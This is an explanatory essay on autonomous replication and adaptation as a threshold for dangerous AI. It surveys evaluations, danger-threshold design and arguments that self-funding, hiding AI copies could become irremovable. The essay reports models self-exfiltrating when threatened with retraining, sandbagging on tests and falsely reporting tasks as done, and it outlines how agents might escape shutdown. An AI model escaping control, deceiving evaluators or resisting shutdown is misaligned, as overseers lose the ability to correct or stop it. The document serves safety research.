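# Autonomous replication and adaptation as a threshold for dangerous AI

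## What autonomous replication means and what a danger threshold does

Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is the ability of an AI system to acquire resources, run copies of itself and adjust to obstacles without human help. ARC Evals, a small group that was then part of the non-profit Alignment Research Center and later became METR, introduced the term in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). The group wanted early warning of models with dangerous capabilities, and it proposed watching for the point at which a model could keep itself running without anyone paying its bills or restarting it after a crash.

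Autonomous replication and adaptation is a candidate for a danger threshold, a level of capability at which developers treat a model as dangerous and take stronger precautions. People still disagree about whether it is the right threshold. Some critics hold that a model could replicate well before it could do serious harm, and others that it could do serious harm without ever replicating.

### The parts of ARA

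A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when a surrounding program, called a harness, repeatedly prompts it for its next action, carries out that action on a computer and returns the result. The model itself is a large file of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run a copy.

An agent of this kind that set out to run somewhere other than its developer's servers would need its weights, which are protected by the developer's security and, for a mid-sized model, take up more than a hundred gigabytes. It would also need a machine to run them on. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, gives a rental price of $5 to $8 an hour for hardware that runs such a model, or about $120 to $190 a day for each copy. The agent would have to earn or steal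 that money, or take over someone else's hardware. It would then have to install the software, load the weights, start the harness and give the copy its instructions.

At this point there is one copy, and it has to stay running. Prepaid computing time runs out, cloud providers close suspicious accounts, and people may search for it. The agent may need to adapt at any step. If it loses a source of income, a website changes its identity checks, or a piece of software fails to install, the agent has to find another way without asking anyone for help.

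An agent has to manage every one of these parts by some route, or the others are of no use to it. Model weights can't run without hardware, and a copy without income stops when it can't pay its bills. If an agent had an 80% chance of managing each of five independent parts, it would manage all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Air and colleagues saw this kind of attrition in practice. Excluding refusals, one model gained full control of the target machine in 64% of runs but produced a working copy in 19%. An agent can try again after a failure, which helps a good deal with a botched installation but much less with a botched theft, because the theft may alert people who can switch the agent off.

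How hard it is to get a model's weights depends on who developed it. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their main models on their own systems and sell access over the internet. Other developers publish theirs, so an agent built on such an open-weight model doesn't need to steal them. In a minority of successful runs, the agents that Air and colleagues tested downloaded the public weights from a model-sharing site instead of copying them from the machine they started on, though nobody had suggested it. Agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install an open-weight model instead. It is debatable whether this counts as self-replication, because the new machine runs a different and probably weaker model, although that model carries on with the same task.

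### Four things that are not ARA

Computer worms were spreading between machines without human control decades before language models, but a traditional worm carries fixed code. It exploits the weakness its author wrote it for, pays for nothing, and stops spreading once owners repair that weakness. Some recent worms spread only a malicious prompt between applications, without copying the models behind them. Language models do blur the boundary between worms and ARA. Air and colleagues started one agent with a single prompt, and it and its copies broke into three machines in turn through three different flaws, installing a full copy on each. They call the deliberate release of such a system an AI worm and discuss it separately from an agent that spreads on its own initiative. Even this chain fell short of ARA, because the researchers had chosen the targets and provided the hardware, and no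 copy had to fund itself or hide.

Self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control, is one way to accomplish one part of ARA. The model still has to find somewhere to run afterward, and it doesn't need to exfiltrate itself if its weights are already public or a person has stolen them. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) lists "Self-Exfiltration and Autonomous Operation" as a single pathway to catastrophic harm, which seems right, since the escape matters because of the operation that follows it.

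A model that copies files when told to is even further from ARA. Copying a file and starting a program are ordinary operations for any agent with a command line. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, rightly describe self-replication as one essential procedure within the ARA threat model. Their agents had access to the destination machine from the start. Headlines about AI systems that "can clone themselves" usually rest on experiments like this, which don't show whether the agent could pay for the clone or keep it running.

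METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Inside the developer's own data centre, such agents could use the weights and processors already there, so they would not need to earn money or smuggle anything out, but they would depend on the company not noticing. METR judged that the agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 could plausibly have started small deployments of this kind, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. An agent might therefore be dangerous in this way and still fail a test of ARA.

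### Ability, inclination and adaptation

ARA is an ability. Whether a model would use that ability is a separate question, which Air and colleagues call propensity. There are good reasons to base a threshold on ability, as ARC Evals did. A tester can measure ability by telling the model to try, but propensity depends on circumstances that nobody can list in advance, and a person with bad intentions can create it with a one-sentence instruction.

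Models' ability to replicate and their inclination to do so may be far apart at present. When the UK government's AI Security Institute introduced *RepliBench*, a set of tests for the component skills of replication, it suggested that a lack of capability, more than a lack of motive, might be keeping models from escaping. The institute's later findings fit that suggestion poorly. Air and colleagues report that success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, while the institute saw no spontaneous attempts to replicate. The lack of spontaneous attempts is only partly reassuring, because researchers have provoked attempts at self-exfiltration in particular situations, for instance by leading a model to believe that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Real deployments may also contain situations that no tester thought of.

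A model's inclination also affects its measured ability. The model with the 19% success rate refused the task in 77 of 124 runs, and counting those refusals as failures lowers its rate to 7%. UK AISI saw subtler cases, such as models that reported a task as finished without having done anything, or that stopped once they noticed the environment was a simulation. A low score can come from reluctance, so evaluators who treat every low score as inability will pass some models they should not.

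Replication and adaptation are also distinct. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that copying a weight file gives an exact duplicate. Natural selection requires variation among offspring, so a population of such duplicates multiplies without evolving. The duplicates can still adapt in the sense ARC Evals had in mind, which is closer to problem-solving. An agent with unchanged weights can still rewrite its harness, keep notes for its successors or switch to another supplier.

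Changing the model itself is harder. Hintze had a small language model teach a "child" model from its own output. The child reproduced the replication instructions almost exactly but picked up only part of its parent's knowledge, and Hintze judges the method technically and economically infeasible for large models for now. Hintze also mentions, but did not test, the possibility of copying the weights and training the copy a little further, which would take less compute. Unless that works, runaway copies would probably improve their tools and tactics but not the underlying model.

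### The self-sovereign agent

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a related idea in economic terms in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. A self-sovereign agent is a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, without ongoing human involvement in keeping it running. It has four properties. *Operational independence* means it works without real-time oversight. *Resource autonomy* means it obtains and spends enough resources to keep running without a fixed sponsor. *Persistence* means it can move or copy itself across providers, so that no single party can easily shut it down. *Adaptive capability* means it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools as conditions change.

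The paper arranges these properties as a ladder of four levels. At level 1 a human sponsor pays for everything and can end the agent by withdrawing its accounts. Level 2 begins at break-even, when expected revenue over some period at least equals operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C

Here C adds up the cost of running the model, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. A level 2 agent has money but still lives in one place, so whoever hosts it can stop it. Level 3 removes that weakness through copying, and its condition is a race:

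λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

To grow, a lineage must produce new working copies faster than old ones are removed. If each copy produced another every week, the lineage would tend to grow if copies survived for two weeks on average and die out if they survived for three days. Level 4 adds reliable self-modification. Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists, but they think one is possible in the near term.

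The table sets their definition beside those of ARC Evals and the UK institute.

| Part | ARC Evals | UK AISI | Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money or computing power | Required | Required | Required, and revenue must cover costs |
| Getting the weights out | Not required | Required | Not required; a copy can rent a model online |
| Running new copies | Required | Required | Required from level 3 |
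| Staying running | Required | Required, including evading human control | Required from level 3 |
| Adapting | Required | No separate component | Required at level 4 |

The row on weights has the largest consequences. ARC Evals left exfiltration out of its definition, so its threshold covers what a model could do after escaping, not whether it could escape, which is left to the developer's security. A self-sovereign agent may never hold any weights. It can copy its code, keys and memory to a new server and pay a model provider by the query, so copying costs little. However, the provider can cut off every copy at once if it can recognise them, and an agent that relies on a single provider arguably fails the paper's own test of persistence. Qu and colleagues also restrict their analysis to agents that keep the goals their developers gave them, typically profit or survival, whereas ARC Evals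 worried chiefly about systems that end up with goals nobody intended.

### What a danger threshold is for

A danger threshold changes what a developer has to show. ARC Evals reasoned that below the threshold, "this AI model can't autonomously replicate" can serve as a safety argument that is simple to state and can be tested by experiment. The argument does not depend on knowing the model's goals. Once a model crosses the threshold, that argument no longer holds, and the developer has to show something else, for example that tight restrictions and strong security contain the model, or that its goals are demonstrably the right ones. ARC Evals sketched the precautions that might then apply: protection of the weights against theft, monitoring that catches unintended actions quickly, and evidence that the model reliably does what its users and developers intend.

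A danger threshold also marks the upper end of the range in which AI is useful but not yet dangerous. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can greatly improve humanity's handling of AI risk, including through safety research, but cannot disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place. He argues that this is an especially good place to slow down, because extra time is far more useful there than earlier, when models can help less. Carlsmith's range ends where AI systems become able to take over, whereas adopting ARA as the danger threshold ends it where they become able to replicate autonomously. If models can replicate well before they can take over, the developer gains a margin of safety but loses part of the useful range. If replication comes after takeover ability, the range includes models that are already dangerous.

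A good threshold must therefore be something evaluators can measure. They cannot responsibly release an agent to see whether it survives, so they test the component skills instead. ARC Evals used twelve tasks that covered the main ones. According to UK AISI, a model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but success on all of them does not prove that it can. One reason, given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, is that loss of control would require a system to combine several capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in real-world environments.

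A model must also reach the threshold early enough before the harm occurs for its developer to put precautions in place. The developer may not have that time if capabilities jump past the threshold between rounds of tests, or if the harm occurs without the model ever replicating.

A danger threshold should also leave useful models below it, or developers will have strong reasons to ignore it. This requirement conflicts with the other two. When ARC Evals tested a model, its staff simulated any step that could cause real harm and answered the agent's emails in place of the recipients. Such tests have to assume that the agent could overcome obstacles it never met, and each assumption lowers the threshold. A lower threshold gives earlier warning, but it also catches models that would not last a week in the real world, and some of those may be the ones most able to help with safety research.

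## The case for replication as an early, measurable warning line

ARC Evals was looking for a threshold that evaluators could test for and that a model would cross before it could cause a catastrophe. Beth Barnes, who ran the group, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), that the idea came from discussions that began around late 2022 with Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, and her colleague Hjalmar Wijk. They discussed what an AI developer could reasonably promise to do, and at what point. Wijk tried to define that point in an August 2023 post, *Autonomous replication and adaptation: an attempt at a concrete danger threshold*.

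### Wijk's threshold

Wijk imagines a system running in a data centre that nobody monitors. The system consists of a model, its harness, its tools and any fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower range of tasks). It starts with a machine to run code on, an internet connection, a copy of its own weights and harness, and a modest sum of money. It meets the threshold if it can then fund and create copies of itself and become plausibly resilient to attempts to stop it.

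Besides earning money, installing copies of itself and adapting, as ARC Evals' definition requires, the system has to leave each copy with roughly the resources the system itself started with. Otherwise, a system could spend everything it had on making one copy, leave that copy with nothing, and still count as having replicated.

Nobody can check in a laboratory whether a system would evade the police or accumulate billions of dollars, so Wijk makes four simplifying assumptions, all of which make the threshold easier to meet. The system only has to go from one copy to a few, on the assumption that a few could become many. It only has to be *plausibly* resilient, which means showing either some skill at staying undetected or an ability to get computing power from several kinds of source. It has to cope with ordinary changes in the world but not with upheavals. Where a step would be too dangerous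 or impractical to carry out, evaluators assume favourable circumstances.

Ordinary changes, for Wijk, are roughly those that a year might bring or that society could make for well under $1 billion, such as an email provider tightening its spam filter or a competitor undercutting the system's prices. The system doesn't have to survive in a world where every bank requires customers to appear in person, or where a new internet protocol ties all activity to a verified human. So a system above Wijk's line could sustain itself in a world that has not yet seriously reacted to it. Whether it could survive a serious reaction is a separate question, and Wijk admits that his argument on it is thin and that he knows little about the subject. He suggests that AI agents would leave fewer traces than a human gang because they have no bodies and no disloyal members.

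Judging a system against the full definition would be expensive and involve a lot of guesswork, so Wijk sketches sets of smaller tasks at three levels of difficulty.

| Level | Examples | What success suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always necessary | Open an email account and a cloud account; install a small language model; fix a minor bug in its own browsing tool | Very little, but failure suggests the system is below the line |
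| Borderline | Build a booking website for a client, a job worth about $2,000; obtain a simulated student's password by deception; run a large model across eight processors | Success at even a few calls for a thorough investigation |
| Beyond the line | Set up a data centre; raise $1 million for a start-up without revealing that it is an AI | The system has probably passed the threshold already |

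Wijk proposed that a developer write a more detailed set of tasks at about the borderline level, then make sure that nobody could use any model it trains to build an agent that succeeds at more than some fraction of them, for example 50%. Anthropic put a 50% trigger into its first safety policy soon afterwards. Wijk treated a worrying score as a reason to study the system closely and, ideally, to write harder tasks, not as proof of danger.

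Like ARC Evals' definition, the post doesn't cover theft of the weights or whether a model is inclined to replicate. Its necessary tasks skip the checks websites use to block bots and don't test earning money. Wijk spends only a few lines on why replication would be dangerous. He describes the post as having the standing of "a talk one might give at a lab meeting", speaks for himself and not for ARC Evals, and asks readers whether the difficulty he chose sets the threshold too early or too late.

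### Testing replication instead of takeover

An evaluator can divide replication into tasks and set them up on a server. No experiment can reproduce a takeover, which would be a single event that depended on how governments, companies and armies responded. In her 2023 talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes said that a few years earlier it would hardly have made sense to ask whether a text predictor could replicate itself. By 2023 an evaluator could say that a model managed steps 1 to 3, went wrong at step 4 and would have another problem at step 10. Unlike a pass or fail, that result gives some idea of how far the model is from being able to replicate.

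Failure on the basic tasks is much more informative than success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators initially give a new model a 10% chance of being able to replicate. A model that can replicate would fail the basic tasks 5% of the time, and one that can't would fail them 90% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it can replicate drops to about 0.6%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 51%, because many models that can open an email account can't run a business.

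The weak point in this calculation is the 5%, which rests on two assumptions. One is that replication requires the skills these tasks test. Wijk concedes that a system might avoid particular steps, for instance by paying a person to do the installation, but he expects any route to need similar skills at a higher level. That seems right for the most basic tasks. However, once models pass those routinely, evaluators have to rely on the borderline tasks, and Wijk thinks a system could fail some of those and still replicate. Failing the tasks therefore becomes weaker evidence of safety as models become more capable.

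Using replication as a warning line also depends on evaluators seeing the model's best work. In 2023 Barnes thought fine-tuning could mostly ensure this, since a model would have to be extremely capable to resist training that rewarded it for doing well. She sounded more worried in a later interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Newer models could write out thousands of words of reasoning before they answered, in some cases where evaluators couldn't see it. Such a model could recognise a test for dangerous abilities and deliberately do a mediocre job. Barnes did not think this was very likely at the time, but if it happened, the test could not distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

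Replication is also only measurable in a fairly loose sense. Besides standing in for the outside world, the people running a test often have to judge whether the agent succeeded. Barnes wasn't worried about the cost of this work, arguing that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run could spend a few percent of that on checking the result. She was more concerned about subjectivity, because a standard should not depend on whether the auditor likes the company. She proposed writing down the human's part in as much detail as possible, and accepted that some discretion would remain.

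### Several dangers, one set of skills

ARC Evals considered how the next few generations of models might cause a catastrophe, and many of the scenarios included a stage at which the model gained resources, made more copies of itself and became hard to shut down. This stage could follow a theft of the model's weights, or it could begin with an agent that sends its queries through a developer's ordinary paid service, unnoticed among millions of customers. If a model can't complete this stage, several dangers become less likely, and evaluators don't need a separate test for each.

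For example, a chatbot whose copies cannot communicate could run a coordinated mass persuasion campaign only if it were extraordinarily persuasive or its copies could somehow coordinate anyway. Agents that can keep notes, share what they learn and acquire money could do the same damage with much less skill. On AXRP, Barnes agreed with the host's summary that AI systems will be dangerous when unconstrained before they are dangerous when constrained. She presented replication as where to look for the earliest serious danger, but said it was not necessarily where most of the risk lay.

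She gave another reason for the line that I find more persuasive than the appeal to shared skills would be alone.

Evaluators test for bioweapon skills, for instance, by trying many prompts and tools and checking the output. As long as a model can't gather resources or improve itself, their best efforts are a reasonable guide to what it can do. A model with a great deal of money and many copies could run the same trial and error on itself at a scale the evaluators could never match, so a clean result on the bioweapons test would be much weaker evidence that it lacks those skills. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* similarly argues that anyone judging such a system would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might achieve over years.

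In 2023, Barnes named two dangers that the replication line does not cover. A model with narrow scientific skill could help someone build a biological weapon even if it was very bad at running a server, and a chatbot with a very large audience could influence many people in the same direction without acting as an agent. Both need their own tests, because a model's failure to replicate is little evidence against either.

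Barnes also expected replication to come before recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a loop. She reasoned that a model that could overhaul its own design should first be able to make a small change to its own harness without crashing itself. That was a fair inference about the models of 2023, which were clumsy at every kind of task. It is weaker for a model that excels at machine-learning research within a company but struggles to earn money or pass identity checks in the outside world. By 2024 Barnes's own group was putting much of its effort into tests of AI research, reasoning that a large speed-up there could quickly lead to any other danger.

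### The off switch and the time to react

A model below the threshold still needs people to keep it running, and they can stop it, so the harm it can do is limited by how long they go on supporting it. ARC Evals argued that if misaligned systems could replicate and resist shutdown, it would be hard to put an upper limit on the damage.

This step is sound only if someone notices the problem and wants to end it. Barnes thought an agent hidden in a developer's customer traffic could cause quite a lot of havoc before it was stopped, unless monitoring was very good. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led METR's 2026 study of rogue deployments. The study suggests that the off switch still worked in early 2026, since agents could not have made such deployments highly robust, but METR expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. The switch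 offers less protection when the person who controls it is the problem. A criminal with a copy of an open-weight model does not want to turn it off, and nobody else can turn off every copy.

A warning line set below the point of harm is supposed to give people time to act. Barnes argued that a developer would most likely build a catastrophically dangerous system either because it wrongly believed the system was safe, or because it knew the risk but feared that a rival would go ahead anyway. A good test helps correct the mistaken belief, and a shared promise to act on the result helps reduce the fear of rivals, since each company knows the others would have to take the same precautions. Companies can make this promise even if they disagree about how close the danger is, because the sceptics don't expect to have to act on it soon.

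How much time the line would give is an empirical question, and nobody had a good answer. When the AXRP host asked how well researchers understood the gap between warning and danger, Barnes mostly described research that remained to be done. She did argue that a warning could be useful even if it came only when the dangerous ability arrived, because harm might not follow immediately. She told 80,000 Hours that the best time to decide whether to proceed is before a big training run starts, when a company can compare its current models with the thresholds and check whether its precautions will be ready. Once the new model exists, someone can steal it, and a company that has spent heavily on it will find it hard not to use it.

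### Benchmark or threat model

People have used ARA as a *benchmark* and as a *threat model*, and the two uses call for different evidence. The benchmark treats the ability to replicate as a proxy for other dangerous abilities, which tend to accompany it and are harder to measure. The threat model describes how copies escape, earn enough to cover their costs, multiply and eventually do serious damage.

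ARA works as a benchmark only if a dangerous model would almost certainly pass the replication tests. Correlation is not enough, because the ability to replicate could rise along with a dangerous ability and still arrive after it. A model that could sabotage its developer from within but failed the tests would be strong evidence against the benchmark. Someone can use ARA this way without believing that runaway copies would achieve anything.

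That same model would not affect the threat model, which depends on facts about the outside world, such as how carefully cloud companies check their customers, how much money an AI agent could earn and how hard governments would look for it. Proof that the authorities could find and remove every copy within a week would seriously weaken the threat model but barely affect the benchmark. The two uses also call for different responses when a model crosses the line. A benchmark result is a reason to test for other dangers and tighten precautions generally, while the threat model is a reason more specifically to protect the weights and prepare to find stray copies. Under the threat model, the possibility that an escape could be irreversible is also central to the case.

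The distinction has not held up well in practice. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* calls ARA a threat model that METR proposed, then treats Anthropic's version as a measure of progress towards gathering resources, exploiting software flaws, deceiving people and surviving alone. In May 2024, the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published a post arguing that the field was neglecting ARA as a threat. One commenter replied that ARA began mainly as a benchmark and that the distinction had been lost. He added that Christiano had told him he regretted how far people were treating ARA as a threat model in its own right. This second-hand report of a private conversation is only modest evidence of what Christiano thinks, but it fits Barnes's description of replication as an early danger and not necessarily the main one.

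Still, readers who mistook ARA for a threat model had some reason to. Wijk's post opens by describing "the risk", in which AI systems make money, spread and hide. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* lists things that a large population of copies might do, including ransomware, blackmail and training more advanced successors. Another commenter on Segerie's post suggested a position in between, that ARA is a reasonable threshold for partially bounding danger. That is probably the most defensible version of the original case. It requires more than a correlation, but it doesn't require believing that runaway copies are the most likely route to disaster.

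METR still uses a benchmark to stand in for the threat of replication, much as the original proposal did, but the benchmark is no longer replication itself. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from 2025, it named "rogue replication" as one of the threat models it was considering. Much of its evidence was a general measure of ability, the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350, and METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor.

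### Why a test needs a safety margin

A test result describes one version of a system, but people keep improving the system after the test by finding better prompts, building tools that suit the model, or fine-tuning it. For this reason, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* warned that its results put no upper bound on the risk from a model. It reported, for example, that the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more of the tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI's additional training had aimed to make it helpful and harmless. The report also said that its tests gave no good assurance about a next generation trained with, say, 100 times as much effective computing power, unless evaluators ran further tests during training.

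Evaluators therefore need to act on a score below the one that worries them. On AXRP, Barnes described two ways to choose that lower score. Evaluators can define the dangerous level and subtract a margin, or they can use the hardest test they are confident a model would pass before it became dangerous, and replace it with a harder one as their understanding improves. They can also give the model extra help, such as hints, a task already broken into parts, or a very large amount of computing power. If it succeeds only with this help, the margin is how much it would have to improve to succeed without it. In her 2023 talk, she described repairing a model's mistakes by hand. If a run goes wrong in three places and evaluators fix all three, the model may finish the task, or it may fail in five new ways.

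Easier sub-tasks can act as the trigger. Suppose replication has five stages, the agent has the same independent chance of passing each, and evaluators consider a 50% chance of completing all five dangerous. The agent reaches that threshold when its chance of passing each stage is about 87%.

| Success at each stage | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 48% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 87% | 50% |
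| 90% | 59% |

An agent that seems safe because it rarely completes a task can become much more successful without anyone training a new model. An agent that passes each of five stages 60% of the time completes the whole task in only 8% of attempts. If users build better tools that halve its failure rate at each stage from 40% to 20%, and a second round of improvements halves it again to 10%, the agent will complete the whole task 59% of the time.

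To catch this in advance, the evaluators can work backwards from the dangerous level, which is 87% success at each stage, or a failure rate of about 13%. If they expect the failure rate to halve up to twice before they next test the model, they should act once it falls to four times that level, about 52%. This means acting at 48% success on the individual stages, a trigger the agent in the example would have set off at the first test. If they expect the failure rate to halve only once, they can wait until success reaches about 74%. The right trigger therefore depends on a forecast of how much other people will improve the agent, and that forecast may well be wrong.

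The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that the stages are independent. If a single weakness, such as losing track of long tasks, causes all the failures, an agent will pass either every stage or none. Then 60% success at each stage means 60% success overall, and the sub-task trigger gives no extra warning. ARC Evals chose tasks with varied obstacles partly so that scores wouldn't jump when one ability improved. Connecting the stages may also be harder than passing them one at a time, in which case the trigger goes off too early, when models are still well short of replicating. Barnes said in 2024 that evaluators lacked a good scale for dangerous ability, on which a point gained near the bottom would mean the same as a point gained near the top.

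## The case for replication as a point of no return

Barnes presented replication as a place to look for the earliest serious danger. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, takes the stronger view that the runaway copies are themselves the danger. He argues that once a model escapes and can fund itself, hide and adapt, nobody will be able to remove it completely, and selection will then favour the copies that are best at preserving themselves.

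### A population nobody can remove

The argument starts with whether an agent can pay for its own processor. Suppose one costs $1 an hour to rent. An agent that earns less than this stops when its funds run out. One that reliably earns more can spend the surplus on another copy, which then does the same. A small improvement in earning power separates the two cases, so the change could be sudden. Segerie thinks the number of copies would probably level off eventually, and he compares the result to an endemic virus.

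He gives practical reasons for thinking the population would be permanent. If the model is open-weight, or someone has leaked it, people will already be sharing the file over peer-to-peer networks. Shutting down the internet would disrupt the logistics that keep cities fed. Restarting every machine at every cloud provider would miss dormant copies on private computers, and anyone who had kept the file could launch it again, so defenders would have to eliminate every copy.

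These arguments apply less strongly to the first replicators. Segerie expects these to be "very dumb" and thinks people could stop them if they caused enough disruption, though he isn't sure society would respond any better than it did to Covid. He expects AI at this stage to do more good than harm overall, which also worries him because people will then have every reason to keep going.

He reserves the phrase "point of no return" for agents with full adaptation, which can hide successfully and resist shutdown. For example, a copy might train itself slightly so that its file no longer matches the digital fingerprint defenders are searching for. He puts the chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control at 60% if AI reaches this stage. This is a personal estimate with no calculation behind it, and it does not cover AI replication without full adaptation. He did not expect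 the first such agents to kill everyone, and he guessed in May 2024 that they might be six months or five years away.

The argument combines two claims, that the copies could not be removed and that they would become steadily more dangerous. The first would not be enough by itself, because societies already live with many things they can't eradicate, such as computer viruses. Richard Ngo, who described ARA as mainly a benchmark, made this point in the comments below the post. He wrote that a permanent nuisance, even one that killed some people, would be small beside the benefits of AI, and that a problem that might arise after an indefinite number of years did not justify talk of a point of no return. Segerie agreed that some of his own wording had gone a bit too far, and said he was very unsure whether the copies would keep improving or stagnate. The case for a point of no return therefore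 depends heavily on whether selection would push the copies towards takeover.

### The selection argument

Segerie takes this part from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which refers to genes or living things.

1. *Variation.* Individuals differ. AI agents could differ in their goals, their planning ability or their picture of the world.
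2. *Retention*, or inheritance. Later individuals resemble earlier ones. Copying gives this directly, but so does building a new agent from an old one or imitating its behaviour.
3. *Differential fitness.* Some variants spread faster than others.

Where all three hold, the traits that help a variant spread become more common, whether or not anyone wants them to. Hendrycks points to the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If offspring resemble their parents exactly, it reduces to:

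Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Let z be 1 for a copy that is good at hiding and 0 for any other, so its average z̄ is the share of good hiders. Let w be the number of successors a copy leaves, with average w̄. If good hiders tend to leave more successors, the covariance between w and z is positive and their share rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of copies are good hiders and leave 1.2 successors a week each, while the rest leave 1.0. Good hiders make up 1.2% of the population after one week and half after about 25 weeks. The full equation has a second term for changes that occur during copying, which can cancel the gain.

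Hendrycks argues that agents that spread would tend to become selfish, meaning that they spread their own information at the expense of others, whatever they intend. He compares an agent that must never break the law with one that only has to avoid getting caught. The second usually follows the law too, but it has more options, so it does better on average. He expects deception, power-seeking and self-preservation to accumulate in the same way over many generations, and AI generations could be very short. Segerie adds that selection would act on goals as well as abilities, and mentions an evolution simulation in which digital organisms played dead to avoid elimination.

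Hendrycks was writing mainly about an economy in which companies and armies choose which AI systems to copy. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that this is closer to breeding than to natural selection. Dogs also satisfy Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds have become meek and obedient because breeders did not let aggressive animals reproduce. Boudry and Friederich therefore focus on who controls reproduction. They accept that domesticated AI systems could be dangerous, since an army could breed them to be lethal, but they see no reason to expect selfishness by default while people do the selecting.

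On balance, this reply supports Segerie. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems which "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money, could be a grave danger for the reasons Hendrycks gives, and runaway replication fits that description. But they point out that selection needs a source of variation, and that most computer viruses copy themselves without any. They add that intelligent agents might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind trial and error. This second reservation is not very comforting, because an agent that tried to become harder to remove could do so faster than evolution would. But the danger would then come from the agent's goals, and the selection argument would add little.

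Ngo called the selection argument "fairly weak" because, as Segerie restated his reasoning in the thread, evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design. Ngo's main objection to the post was that runaway agents would fall behind AI companies with far more computing power. Segerie accepted the point about speed and said he had explained himself badly. He had in mind an agent that would also benefit from the work of the whole open-source community, as people found ways to shrink models and run them on ordinary machines. That is more plausible than blind evolution, though it means that people would do much of the adapting.

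### Evolution in very small language models

In November 2026, Hintze tested whether language models can meet Lewontin's conditions. Most of the experiments used tiny models, with roughly 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights), so that Hintze could rebuild them in every generation.

Each model carried a "genome", a piece of text that could be run as a program. The program built a new model and trained it on the genome, so the new model learned to reproduce that text. A surrounding program, which Hintze calls the box, then ran whatever text the new model produced without inspecting or correcting it, so any mistake in the copy was a mutation.

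Hintze followed the first design for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. Of the 60, 43 were exact copies. The other 17 contained errors, all of them lethal, because almost any change to working code breaks it. One offspring, for example, saved its model under a misspelled name, and the box could not find it. Hintze then added comments to the genome. A computer ignores comments when it runs a program, so an error in one offspring's comment did no harm, and all 20 of that offspring's children inherited it. Heritable variation is therefore possible in a language model if the genome has parts that can change without breaking the program.

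Selection also improved both copying accuracy and skill at a task. Hintze started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor replicator, only about 5.5% of whose offspring were exact copies, and gave each member a fixed amount of computing power. The population nearly collapsed, with only 7 to 12 viable members in some early generations, but after 16 generations 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the improvement. In a separate lineage, Hintze selected for skill at a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The lineage reached a perfect score after 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one processor. It could adapt so quickly because it mostly varied the part of its genome that played the game, not the copying code.

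The version closest to a runaway agent copied its weights directly and changed a few at random. Hintze ran 400 populations of these, at four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. Their scores on the same game started at 50% and rose on average to only 57 to 60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out. Twelve others at that rate stopped mutating because the models had come to write the line of code that made the mutations as a comment, which the computer skipped. Models with this error took over because none of their offspring were lethal mutants. When Hintze penalised exact copying to prevent this, all 80 further populations died out.

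A replicator benefits from copying itself accurately, and software can copy itself perfectly, at which point it stops evolving. This weakens the claim that selection would drive runaway copies towards takeover. Hintze concludes that large, capable models are not currently on this path, but warns about small ones, describing a tiny replicator selected to exploit a security weakness as within reach.

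The experiments provide less evidence about agents that change something other than their weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 post, considers agents built on OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into a persistent assistant. About 50 kilobytes of text distinguishes one such agent from another. This text holds the agent's instructions and personality, and the agent can add to it. The post points out that such agents can mutate quite freely and still function. A misspelled word can break a program, but a language model will usually follow a misspelled instruction. Evolution could therefore begin sooner among these agents than among copied weights, though Hintze's study did not test this.

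It would also be a more limited kind of evolution, because the underlying model caps what rewritten instructions can achieve. Selection could plausibly favour agents that make many copies of themselves, hide well and avoid people who might switch them off. This could happen even without new mutations, if different people had released agents with different instructions. Selection on instructions seems much less likely to produce the ability to overpower a government. The argument therefore gives a fair reason to expect agents to become more persistent, but only a weak one to expect takeover, unless they also obtain better models, which they might do by downloading new ones as developers publish them.

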